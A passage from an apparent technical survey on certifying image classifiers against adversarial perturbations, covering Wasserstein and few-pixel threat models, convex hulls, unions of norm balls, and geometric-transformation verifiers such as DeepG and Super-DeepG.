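We can read λ as the penalty for moving one unit of brightness by one pixel. For a given λ, each pixel's brightness moves to the pixel j where ν_j, minus λ times the distance moved, is highest. The term λδ is the penalty for the total movement δ that the adversary is allowed.

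Take three pixels in a row with x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), ν = (3, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1. The total brightness is 1.5, so δ = 0.15. The adversary's best move is to shift brightness from the middle pixel to the first, which raises νᵀz by 5 per unit moved. Shifting 0.15 units raises νᵀz from 1 to 1.75. In the dual formula, λ = 5 gives the same answer, 0.75 + 0.5·(3 − 2 + 1) = 1.75, while λ = 4 gives 2.1 and λ = 6 gives 1.9, both overestimates.

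Wu and colleagues needed the transport plan as well as the value for their attack. They found the plan hard to recover even with the best λ, because many plans can be equally good and a tiny numerical error can produce one that exceeds the limit. They therefore solved a smoothed version of the problem. A single backward pass can be done without the plan, so it avoids this difficulty.

Computation is a larger obstacle. If brightness cannot move between colour channels, testing one value of λ on a CIFAR-10 image requires about 3.1 million comparisons of pixel pairs, roughly a thousand times the work of a dual norm. Wu and colleagues save time by allowing moves only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. This is harmless in an attack, since every image the attack finds is still in the ball, but it would be unsafe in a certificate because it leaves out part of the adversary's set. A safe version could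 keep the 25 pixels in the neighbourhood and replace all the others with a single bound. The others are at least three pixels away, so none can contribute more than the largest weight minus 3λ.

The formula also omits the pixel range, so it allows pixel values above 1, which can make an attack appear much stronger than it is. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the strongest attack of Wu and colleagues reduced accuracy to 42.6% without the range limit, but only to 63.4% after they adjusted the images to respect it. They attribute the large difference to MNIST's many white pixels, which cannot get any brighter.

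Wasserstein balls of the usual radii are too small to cover even a one-pixel shift of an image. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel moves its centre of mass by one pixel, so any transport plan must move the brightness an average of at least one pixel, and the ball needs a radius of at least 1. At half that radius, the attack of Wu and colleagues already reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network to zero, although adversarial training raised it to 59.7%. The Wasserstein ball also excludes any uniform change of brightness, because the total brightness must stay the same.

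### Graph cuts

For some sets, nobody can compute the conjugate efficiently, but a useful upper bound is available. Dvijotham and colleagues list spanning trees and cuts among the discrete sets that meet their condition. In both cases, z has one entry per edge of a graph, equal to 1 if the edge belongs to the chosen tree or cut and 0 otherwise.

A spanning tree connects all the nodes without forming a loop. To find the tree with the largest total weight, one goes through the edges from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one that does not close a loop. This method is fast and exact for weights of any sign.

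A cut divides the nodes into two groups and consists of the edges between them. Here σ is the largest total weight of any cut, where the weights ν come from the network and can have either sign. Computing it is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, whereas finding the minimum-weight cut is easy when no weight is negative. The list is therefore wrong about cuts if the condition requires an exact maximum for every ν.

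A certificate can use a relaxation instead. Give each node i a number s_i, which is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The edge between i and j is in the cut when s_i·s_j = −1, so the total weight of the cut is the sum of ν_ij·(1 − s_i·s_j)/2 over all edges. The relaxation replaces the products s_i·s_j with the entries X_ij of a symmetric matrix that has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. Every cut gives such a matrix, but many such matrices don't come from cuts, so the new maximum is at least as large as the old one. Finding the new maximum is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

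In a triangle whose three edges each have weight 1, any cut contains at most two edges, so σ = 2. The semidefinite relaxation allows X_ij = −1/2 for every edge, which gives 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The crudest bound counts every edge with a positive weight and gives 3, so the relaxation reduces the error from 1 to 0.25.

### Separation oracles

In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) ask which constraint sets allow efficient robust training in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes. Their answer uses a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it belongs to the set or returns a flat boundary with the point on one side and the whole set on the other.

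A polynomial-time algorithm can provably find a linear classifier that is right on every allowed version of every training example, if one exists, when B(x) is convex and has an efficient separation oracle. The algorithm tests a candidate classifier by searching B(x) for a point on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Each such point rules out a whole region of candidates, and the algorithm continues with the rest.

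An approximate separation oracle is also necessary, even to decide whether a given linear classifier is robust at x. If we had a fast procedure for that decision, we could separate a point from B(x) by searching for a linear classifier that puts all of B(x) on one side and the point on the other, using the procedure to check each candidate. Since σ determines whether a linear classifier is robust, evaluating the conjugate and separating points from the set are nearly the same problem. For example, an efficient separation oracle for the convex hull of all cuts of a graph would solve max-cut, so none exists unless P = NP.

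"Efficient" means polynomial time, which can still be far too slow. In the proof's search method, the number of oracle calls grows with the square of the number of inputs, and for 3,072 inputs that square is over nine million. The result does not extend to much richer classifiers. Montasser and colleagues cite a proof that robust training against ℓ∞ changes is already intractable for classifiers that threshold a quadratic function of the input, even though ordinary training of the same classifiers is easy. They say their theorem could also apply to rotations and translations of images, if given an efficient separation oracle for those sets.

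## Non-convex sets and the limit set by the convex hull

The theorem of Montasser and colleagues requires B(x) to be convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of rotated copies of a photograph is not convex, because the average of a copy turned five degrees to the left and one turned five degrees to the right is a double exposure, which no rotation produces. The dual bound of Wong and colleagues still applies to such a set, because νᵀz has a largest value over any closed and bounded set, convex or not. But the resulting certificate also covers the double exposures, so certification is impossible if the classifier gets one of them wrong.

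### A set and its hull have the same conjugate

The convex hull of a set S is the smallest convex set that contains S. It consists of all weighted averages of points in S,

w = λ₁z₁ + … + λ_m z_m,

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. For any such w, νᵀw is the same weighted average of the numbers νᵀz₁, …, νᵀz_m. None of these exceeds σ_S(ν), so neither does their average. The conjugate of the hull is therefore no larger than the conjugate of S. It is also no smaller, because the hull contains S. The two are equal for every ν, and they stay equal if we add any missing boundary points to get the closed convex hull.

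The conjugate σ also determines the closed convex hull of S, and it contains no other information about S. If w lies outside this hull, a hyperplane strictly separates w from it. A vector ν normal to the hyperplane and pointing towards w then gives νᵀw > σ(ν).

The constraint set enters the dual bound only through σ, once in the input term and again in the ranges of the hidden units. Since σ is the same for a set and its closed convex hull, the bound must also hold for an adversary who can choose any point in the hull. Better weights and tighter ReLU relaxations can at best raise the bound to the smallest margin over the hull. The same is true of branch and bound on the signs of the hidden units, which repaired the ball's certificate in the two-input network.

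For a linear classifier, replacing S with its convex hull does not loosen the bound, because a linear margin has the same minimum over both sets. A nonlinear margin can have a lower minimum over the hull, which makes the bound looser.

### A point on an arc

Take the point (1, 0) and let the adversary rotate it about the origin by up to 30° either way. The constraint set is an arc of the unit circle. For ν = (a, b), the largest νᵀz is ‖ν‖₂ if ν points towards the arc. Otherwise the maximum is at the nearer end of the arc, and

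σ(ν) = 0.866a + 0.5|b|.

The smallest first coordinate on the arc is −σ(−1, 0) ≈ 0.866. The smallest ℓ2 ball centered at (1, 0) that contains the arc has radius 2 sin 15° ≈ 0.518, the straight-line distance from (1, 0) to either end, so it gives a much looser lower bound of 0.482.

The hull of the arc is the region between the arc and the chord that joins its ends. Suppose a classifier accepts every point whose norm is above 0.9, with margin ‖z‖₂ − 0.9. All points on the arc have norm 1, so the classifier is robust there with a margin of 0.1. But the hull also contains the midpoint of the chord, (0.866, 0), which has a norm of only 0.866. The classifier rejects this point, so no certificate that uses only σ can succeed.

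For any unit vector u, ‖z‖₂ is at least uᵀz, so uᵀz − 0.9 is a linear lower bound on the margin. The best choice, u = (1, 0), gives 0.866 − 0.9 = −0.034, which is negative, so the calculation fails to certify a positive margin.

We can split the arc in the middle and certify each half separately. Each half's chord is at least cos 15° ≈ 0.966 from the origin. If u points at the middle of the half, the lower bound on the margin is 0.966 − 0.9 = 0.066. Both halves pass, so the classifier is certified on the whole arc.

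Splitting works because the hulls of the two halves leave out part of the hull of the whole arc, including the region around (0.866, 0) where the classifier fails. But each half needs its own linear bound. If we used the same ν for both and took the larger of the two conjugates, as the rule for unions allows, we would get the conjugate of the whole arc and the same failed bound of −0.034.

With m equal pieces, the point of each hull nearest the origin has norm cos(30°/m). The shortfall from 1 is 0.134 for one piece, 0.034 for two and 0.009 for four, so doubling the number of pieces cuts it to about a quarter. If the classifier accepted only norms above 0.999, the certificate would need 12 pieces.

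### Regions with a hole

The exact conjugate of a non-convex set can still give a much tighter bound than the conjugate of a box around it. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) checks the safety of control systems whose states range over a union of polytopes. It takes a linear upper bound from auto_LiRPA, maximises it over each polytope with a linear program and keeps the largest result.

In one test, a spacecraft approaching a dock must stay below a speed limit. Its permitted positions form an octagon with a small square around the dock cut out, and four polytopes cover this region. The limit holds if a certain function is negative throughout the region. For a diagonal side of the velocity limit, the linear bound reached +23.1 at a corner of the enclosing box, outside the octagon. Its maximum over the permitted region was −0.82, which proved the property without any splitting.

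The improvement comes from following the octagon's slanted sides, not from excluding the hole. The convex hull of an octagon with a hole in the middle is the full octagon, so one linear program over the full set of positions and velocities would have given the same −0.82. If the property failed inside the hole, only splitting the set could help.

For a robot arm with two joints, Yarbrough and colleagues divided the states into 3,068 regions, 756 of them non-convex. Replacing the last step of α,β-CROWN with exact maximisation reduced the number of subproblems from 303,942 to 167,795. In the region that had needed the most subproblems, the number fell from 36,372 to 1,890, although that region is convex. Total computing time fell by only about 9%, partly because solving the linear programs also takes time.

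### Changing a few pixels

The few-pixel adversary may change any t pixels. The set of allowed changes is called an ℓ0 ball, although ℓ0, the count of non-zero changes, is not really a norm. With three pixels and t = 2, the set consists of three flat squares that cross at x. For a 28 × 28 image and t = 5, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose the pixels.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found an exact description of the hull. Each pixel's score is its change divided by the largest change the pixel range allows in that direction, so an unchanged pixel scores 0 and a pixel at its limit scores 1. If pixels range from −1 to 1, a pixel that moves from 0.7 to 0.3 changes by 0.4 out of a possible 1.7 and scores about 0.235. The hull is the set of all images in the pixel range whose scores add up to at most t. For a mid-grey image, this is the clipped ℓ1 ball that gave the exact worst case for a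 linear function.

One half of the proof is short. Every image in the few-pixel set meets both conditions, and each condition defines a convex set, so the hull meets them too. The other half uses extreme points, which are points that do not lie midway between two other points of the set. Any closed, bounded convex set is the hull of its extreme points, so it is enough to show that these all belong to the few-pixel set:

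- If two pixels have scores strictly between 0 and 1, we can raise one score and lower the other by the same small amount, or do the reverse. The image lies midway between the two results, so it is not extreme.
- If only one pixel has such a score, the total is not a whole number and must be below t. That pixel can move slightly either way, so again the image is not extreme.

Every score at an extreme point is therefore 0 or 1, and at most t scores are 1, so at most t pixels have changed.

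The conjugate is still νᵀx plus the sum of the t largest single-pixel gains. A colour pixel's gain is the total over its three channels. With ν = (3, −2, 1) and t = 2 again, but x = 0 and pixels between −1 and 1, the gains are now 3, 2 and 1, so σ(ν) = 5. The unclipped ℓ1 ball gives 6. The box of all images also gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, by coincidence. Ten more pixels of weight 1 would raise the box's value to 16 and leave the other two unchanged.

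Certificates for whole images often fail even with the exact conjugate. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the rule with t = 1 on images that an exact verifier had already proved robust.

| Network | Robust images | Certified in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, four convolutional networks | 95, 93, 94, 94 | 36, 57, 43, 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional networks | 75, 83 | 0, 0 |
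| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 61 | 0 |

The hull for t = 1 includes images in which every pixel has changed a little, and the networks may make mistakes on some of those. The bounds inside the networks may also be too loose. The counts do not show which of these is responsible.

Verifiers therefore split the set. CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks, chooses groups of pixels so that any t pixels appear together in at least one group. It certifies the groups one by one and breaks up those that fail. Originally it let all the pixels in a group change at once, so each piece was a box. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen limited the changes to t pixels within each group and used the sum of the t largest gains as the bound. This let CoVerD certify larger groups and made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

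The newer verifier in *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can also split by requiring particular pixels to be among those changed. Each piece has a set of focus pixels and a number l, and at most t − l changed pixels may lie outside the focus set. The conjugate is the sum of the l largest gains among the focus pixels and the t − l largest gains among all the pixels not yet counted. In the three-pixel example, if the focus set contains only the third pixel and l = 1, the total gain is 1 + 3 = 4, compared with 5 for the whole set.

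A 28 × 28 image needs only 784 such pieces, one per focus pixel, and verifying a piece also verifies every combination that includes its pixel. If a piece fails, the verifier fixes a second pixel, and so on. Once it has fixed all t pixels, it sends the problem to an exact solver.

Deng and colleagues compared three verifiers at t = 5 on 740 cases from 11 networks, excluding images with a known attack and allowing 30 minutes per image. FocusBranch certified 641, CoVerD with the rule for the t largest gains certified 375, and the original CoVerD certified 100. On convolutional networks, much of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing many pieces at once on the graphics card. At t = 6, FocusBranch certified 367 of 646 cases. The networks have at most about 35,000 neurons, and the only CIFAR-10 test used ten images and t = 3.

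### Unions of norm balls

The convex hull can be an advantage when the constraint set is a union of norm balls. Suppose the adversary may choose any point in an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ or an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, both centred on x, and neither ball contains the other. The conjugate of the union is νᵀx plus the larger of ε₁‖ν‖∞ and ε∞‖ν‖₁. A certificate that uses this conjugate covers the union's convex hull, so it also covers a fairly large ℓ2 ball inside the hull.

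An ℓ2 ball of radius r fits inside the hull if r‖ν‖₂ never exceeds the larger of ε₁‖ν‖∞ and ε∞‖ν‖₁. The larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, which here is √(ε₁ε∞‖ν‖∞‖ν‖₁). Each squared weight is at most ‖ν‖∞ times its absolute value, so ‖ν‖₂² ≤ ‖ν‖∞‖ν‖₁. The square root is then at least √(ε₁ε∞)·‖ν‖₂, so an ℓ2 ball of radius √(ε₁ε∞) always fits.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the exact radius for every p. For ℓ2 it is

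ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. This equals √(ε₁ε∞) when the ratio is a whole number. It does not depend on the number of pixels, whereas the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union itself shrinks as that number grows.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) applies both formulas to CIFAR-10 with the usual radii of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has a radius of about 0.22, and the largest inside the hull has a radius of about 0.614 (the paper reports 0.6178, but its formula gives 0.614). The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lies between the two, so a certificate for the hull would cover it, but one for the union alone would not.

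A linear classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust on their convex hull, but a deep network may not be, because separate certificates for the two balls can rely on different linear bounds. The 2019 certificate avoids this problem by working in a region around x where no ReLU switches, so the network is linear. It measures the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from x to the nearest point where a ReLU switches or the predicted class changes, and substitutes them for ε₁ and ε∞ in the formula. Croce and Hein also added a term to the training objective that pushes the ReLU and decision boundaries away from the training images.

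The resulting networks were the first with useful guarantees for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. On MNIST, at radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, existing verifiers certified 79.2% of 1,000 test images against all three balls. On CIFAR-10, at radii of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, they certified 35.4%, and ordinary accuracy was 53.0%. With ten other training methods, the certified share never exceeded 0.1% on MNIST or 2% on CIFAR-10.

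Training for one ball gives little protection against another at larger radii too. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained for certificates in ℓ∞ at 8/255 had only 6.0% certified accuracy in ℓ2 at 0.5, and that a network trained for ℓ2 had none in ℓ∞. The paper's method trains on both balls, and an image counts as certified only if it is certified for every ball in the union.

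There is some evidence, though no proof, that deep networks behave as the convex hull predicts. In their 2022 experiments, Croce and Hein fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks only. They varied the two radii but kept their product fixed, so the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull stayed roughly the same size, while the largest one inside the union ranged in radius from 0.13 to 0.44. If only the union mattered, ℓ2 robustness should have varied a lot, but it was similar in every case. These measurements come from attacks, so they support the prediction but don't certify any image.

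### Fractional ℓp sets

For p between 0 and 1, the formula (|d₁|^p + … + |d_n|^p)^(1/p) measures the size of a change but is no longer a norm. The set of changes of size at most ε has sides that curve inwards and spikes along the axes. With two pixels, p = 1/2 and ε = 1, an adversary who changes both pixels equally can change each by at most 0.25, compared with 0.5 in the ℓ1 ball.

The conjugate does not reflect this difference. If we ignore the pixel range, the tips of the spikes are the corners of the ℓ1 ball of radius ε, and the whole set lies inside that ball. Its convex hull is therefore the ℓ1 ball, and σ(ν) = νᵀx + ε‖ν‖∞ for every p up to 1. A certificate based on σ therefore gives the same bound for the smaller set as for the ℓ1 ball.

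In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓ_p Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) avoid the conjugate with a form of smoothing. They divide the range of each pixel value into random intervals, and the base classifier receives only the ends of the interval that contains the value. The smoothed classifier averages the scores over many such divisions. An adversary who moves a value by δ affects the base classifier only if a dividing point falls between the old value and the new one. For intervals of width Λ, this happens with probability min(δ/Λ, 1). Levine and Feizi mix intervals of different widths to make this probability δ^p/α, where α is a constant they choose.

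The sum of these probabilities over all the values limits how far any averaged score can move. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the top two differ by m, the answer cannot change as long as the sum of the δ^p is below αm/2. The certificate is deterministic, even though the intervals are random in principle. Pixels take only 256 values, and the method coordinates the divisions across pixels, so a fixed list of 1,000α divisions gives the exact average. The largest α in the main experiments is 18, which requires 18,000 runs of the network per image.

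The radii look large because of the power 1/p. A radius of 40 for p = 1/2 allows the sum of the √δ to reach √40 ≈ 6.3, enough to change six of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image completely. At that radius, Levine and Feizi certified 42.26% of test images, while converting certificates from an earlier ℓ1 version of the method gave at most 28.70%. For p = 1/3 and a radius of 720, which allows eight complete changes, the figures were 20.84% and 6.07%. The new classifier was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 64.30% compared with 50.11%. Levine and Feizi knew of no attacks that used a limit with fractional p, so the practical need for these certificates is less clear.

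## Rotation, translation and other transformations with few parameters

A photograph that an adversary may rotate behaves like the point on the arc, but in more dimensions. As the angle changes, all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image change together, and the image moves along a curve in the space of possible images. The transformation parameters θ are the few numbers that fix its place on the curve, such as one angle for a rotation. A translation has two parameters and traces out a curved surface instead. Write g(θ) for the transformed image and Θ for the small box from which the adversary chooses θ, for example all angles from −10° to 10°. The constraint set is then

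B(x) = { g(θ) : θ in Θ }.

A transformation with d parameters turns an image into a set of images with at most d dimensions, however many pixels the image has, so any norm ball that contains the set is vastly larger. But the set curves differently for every image. For most transformations σ has no simple formula, so a certificate has to use an upper bound on it.

### Brightness and contrast

Changes of brightness and contrast do have a formula. A contrast change α and a brightness change β turn a pixel value x_i into (1 + α)x_i + β. This is affine in the parameters, meaning linear plus a constant. If α lies between −A and A, and β between −B and B, then

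σ(ν) = νᵀx + A·|νᵀx| + B·|sum of the entries of ν|.

The brightness shift in the two-input network is the case A = 0. With x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), ν = (3, −2, 1), A = 0.1 and B = 0.05, the formula gives 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. These changes can move each pixel by up to 0.1, so the smallest ℓ∞ ball around x that contains them has radius 0.1. The conjugate for that ball is 1.6.

The formula ignores clipping, the step in which image software sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Ignoring this range was safe for norm balls but is not safe here, because clipping can produce images that no unclipped change of brightness produces. For example, when brightness rises by 0.05, a white pixel stays at 1 while the grey pixels get lighter. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) includes clipping in its definition of the transformation. Clipping can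 be handled as an extra layer in front of the network, since clipping a number t gives max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), the difference of two ReLUs. The dual bound is exact for pixels that never reach a limit and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest.

### Inverse mapping and bilinear interpolation

Rotation moves brightness from one pixel to another. Software computes a rotated image by going through the pixels of the new image and asking where each value should come from. For the pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, the inverse rotation gives the source point

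u = i cos θ + j sin θ, v = −i sin θ + j cos θ.

Going forwards instead, from old pixels to new ones, could leave gaps. Translation, scaling and shearing (which slants the image) have similar inverse formulas.

The source point usually falls between pixels, so the software blends the four nearest ones. The usual rule is bilinear interpolation:

I(u, v) = sum over all pixels (k, l) of x_kl · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|).

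A source point at (2.25, 3.5) takes 37.5% of its value from each of the pixels (2, 3) and (2, 4), and 12.5% from each of (3, 3) and (3, 4). If the point lies outside the original frame, most benchmarks fill in black.

Each pixel of g(θ) is therefore a continuous function of θ. It is smooth while the source point stays among the same four pixels, and it can have a kink when the point crosses into another group of four. Near the edge of an image, a source point may pass over several strokes of a digit as the angle changes, so the pixel's value can rise and fall several times.

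### Why separate pixel ranges are loose

The simplest way to bound σ is to find each pixel's lowest and highest values over Θ and treat the pixels as independent, which replaces the curve with a box.

Suppose a picture is black except for one white pixel, and the adversary may shift it sideways by δ, between 0 and 1 pixel. Interpolation gives the white pixel and its neighbour the values (1 − δ, δ), which always add up to 1. Each value separately ranges from 0 to 1, so the box formed by these ranges also contains (1, 1), which adds up to 2, and (0, 0), where the white pixel has disappeared. For ν = (1, 1), σ is 1 for the set of shifted pictures and 2 for the box.

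As in the two-input network, the box also makes the ranges of hidden units too wide. A unit that computes z₁ + z₂ − 1.5 before its ReLU always gets −0.5 on the real images, but the box gives it a range from −1.5 to 0.5.

### The dual norm in parameter space

A better bound keeps track of how each pixel depends on θ. Suppose we have two linear functions for every pixel i, one below its value and one above, for all θ in Θ:

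a_iᵀθ + b_i ≤ g_i(θ) ≤ A_iᵀθ + B_i.

To bound νᵀg(θ) from above, we use the upper function for every pixel with a positive weight and the lower function for every pixel with a negative one. The total is again linear in θ. Call it cᵀθ + e, where

c = sum of ν_i·A_i over the positive weights + sum of ν_i·a_i over the negative weights,

and e is the same sum with B_i and b_i. If Θ is a box with centre θ₀ and half-widths r_j, the largest value is

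σ(ν) ≤ cᵀθ₀ + e + sum over j of r_j·|c_j|.

This is the norm-ball formula applied to parameters instead of images. When all the half-widths equal r, the last term is r‖c‖₁, because the parameters lie in an ℓ∞ ball and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. For parameters in an ℓ2 ball, it would be r‖c‖₂. The list c has d entries, so for a rotation, where d = 1, the norm is the absolute value of a single number.

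For the shifted dot, both pixel values are already linear in δ. With ν = (1, 1), the slopes −1 and 1 cancel, so c = 0, e = 1 and the bound is exactly 1.

When a pixel's value is not linear, a gap remains between its value and the two lines. If the gap is s at every pixel, the bound on σ rises by up to s‖ν‖₁, as much as it would if the adversary could also add ℓ∞ noise of size s. A gap of 0.01 is larger than the radius of the smaller standard CIFAR-10 ball, which is 2/255, or about 0.008. Much of the work on geometric certificates is about reducing this gap.

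### How DeepG finds the lines

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG that fits the lines to the whole transformation at once, from inverse mapping to final pixel value. For the lower line of each pixel, it takes three steps:

1. Sample some parameters θ, compute the pixel's value at each, and use linear programming to find the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap. The line may still be too high between samples.
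2. Bound the largest amount by which the line exceeds the true value anywhere in Θ. This uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the difference can change with θ. On an interval of width w, the difference can exceed its value at the midpoint by at most Lw/2. DeepG keeps dividing the interval with the highest upper bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest difference it has found.
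3. Lower the line by that bound, which makes it valid everywhere.

The upper line works the same way in reverse.

Balunović and colleagues give the example of an MNIST digit rotated by an angle φ between 0 and π/4. At five sampled angles from 0.1 to 0.7 radians, one pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.9φ, but it is not a valid lower bound because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel is brighter than 1. The second step finds a largest violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG subtracts both and gets 0.97 − 0.9φ.

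They also prove that, with enough samples, the average gap exceeds the smallest that a single line can achieve by at most the tolerance plus an arbitrarily small amount. Few samples are enough in practice. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1 gave an average distance of 0.032 between the lower and upper lines, and 54.8% of the images passed. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 cut the distance to 0.010 and raised the share to 96.5%, with almost no extra time. With 10,000 samples and a much smaller tolerance, the share was 98.2%, but computing the lines took 46.1 seconds instead of 1.2.

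DeepG passes its lines to DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear relaxations. The next table compares DeepG with separate ranges for each pixel, using the same divisions of Θ and about the same running time. The percentages are out of the correctly classified images in a set of 100 test images.

| Dataset and transformation | Separate pixel ranges | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
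| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

Balunović and colleagues trained the networks on randomly transformed images and against ℓ∞ attacks, which greatly increased the share of images that could be certified. For MNIST translations, that share was 12.0% with normal training, 20.2% with ℓ∞ training alone, 46.5% with random translations alone, and 77.0% with both. Engstrom and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training by itself does little to protect against rotations and shifts, but it makes a network less sensitive to the slack in the lines, which acts like pixel noise.

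On larger networks, the verifier takes most of the time. For a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2°, the verifier certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images using DeepG's lines and 1.3% using separate ranges. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds per image, and the verifier then took an average of 528 seconds.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG calls a linear-programming solver for every pixel and then runs a search whose steps depend on one another, so it cannot make good use of a graphics card. Super-DeepG, introduced in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), replaces both parts with formulas that can be evaluated for all pixels at once.

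The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise moving it up would reduce the gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the point of contact. The other samples set a minimum and maximum slope, and the average gap depends linearly on the slope, so the best slope is one of these two limits. Super-DeepG keeps the candidate line with the smallest average gap, which is the line the solver would have found.

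Instead of searching, it divides Θ into N equal intervals, evaluates the difference at each midpoint and adds the Lipschitz correction. Keeping the correction within ε requires N to be at least Lw/(2ε), where w is the width of Θ. The largest Lipschitz bound that Cohen and colleagues used for MNIST rotations was 29 per radian. With that bound, a single midpoint over a one-degree range would leave a correction of about 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. About 250 midpoints would reduce it to 0.001.

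The comparison with DeepG used the same networks and 100 test images per row. Each method split the parameter range and certified the pieces separately, which helps because a shorter piece of the curve has a smaller convex hull.

| Dataset and transformation | Accuracy on unaltered images | DeepG: certified accuracy and time per image | Super-DeepG: certified accuracy and time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
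| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98%, 210.72 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| MNIST, translation up to 1 pixel each way | 99% | 98%, 460.93 s | 98%, 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65%, 2,389.70 s | 65%, 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79% | 69%, 248.13 s | 75%, 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 72% | 69%, 278.29 s | 69%, 0.71 s |

The largest speedup, for MNIST rotations, is 526-fold. Some of it comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an older 20-core processor and Super-DeepG ran on a data-centre graphics card. Cohen and colleagues say that their DeepG times are slower than those originally published. Yang and colleagues had also timed DeepG on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° and measured 78.18 seconds per image, with the same certified accuracy of 65%. Super-DeepG's fastest run on that task used only ten samples per line and took 1.90 seconds, about 41 times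 faster than the earlier DeepG time. That is still enough to make much finer splitting practical.

Super-DeepG is part of the auto_LiRPA library, where the transformation becomes the first layer of the network. The library's final linear bounds are therefore functions of θ, not of the pixels.

### Piecewise-linear bounds

A single line cannot closely follow a curve, so *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several. The method divides Θ into parts, fits a line to the samples in each part, and requires every line to stay below all the samples. After the Lipschitz correction, each line is a valid lower bound on the whole of Θ, so the highest line at each θ also gives a valid bound. Upper bounds work the same way, using the lowest line. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method settled up to 32% more verification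 cases than earlier methods.

With these bounds, the largest value of νᵀg(θ) no longer has a dual-norm formula, but the upper bound on νᵀg(θ) is a concave function of θ, which is easy to maximise when θ has only one or two variables. The lines cannot follow a dip in the middle of an upper bound or a bump in the middle of a lower one. At best, they describe the convex hull of the pixel's graph, so a wide range of angles still needs splitting.

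The evidence so far favours splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces over bounding each piece with extra lines. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° in pieces of 6°, Cohen and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 91% at 28.3 seconds per image for the piecewise-linear method of Batten and colleagues. Super-DeepG reached 86% in 1.14 seconds on the same pieces. With pieces of 1°, it certified every correctly classified image, or 98% of the total, in 0.40 seconds. Part of the time difference comes from the verifier, because Batten and colleagues use a mixed-integer programming solver, which is precise but slow on large networks.

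*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the piecewise-linear method to camera movements. Two photographs of a flat object, such as a road sign, are related by a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. The coordinates of the source point are then fractions whose denominator depends on θ. The Lipschitz constant would be infinite if the denominator reached zero, but for the cameras studied this happens only when the camera turns sideways by 72° or more.

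On 100 MNIST images, they verified 76% for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. They did not split these ranges, so the fall may be due more to loose bounding lines than to errors of the network. They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible and that had not been trained for robustness. They proved that it stayed correct for 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when the camera turned by up to 1°.

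### Bounding each operation separately

DeepG treats each pixel value as a single function of θ. One can instead write the transformation as a sequence of simple operations (sine, cosine, absolute value, maximum, product) and bound each in turn. Semantify-NN, which Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, expresses the transformation as extra network layers in front of the classifier, so an existing verifier can handle both, but each operation adds looseness to the bounds.

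Balunović and colleagues measured the effect by writing linear bounds for the individual operations and comparing them with DeepG.

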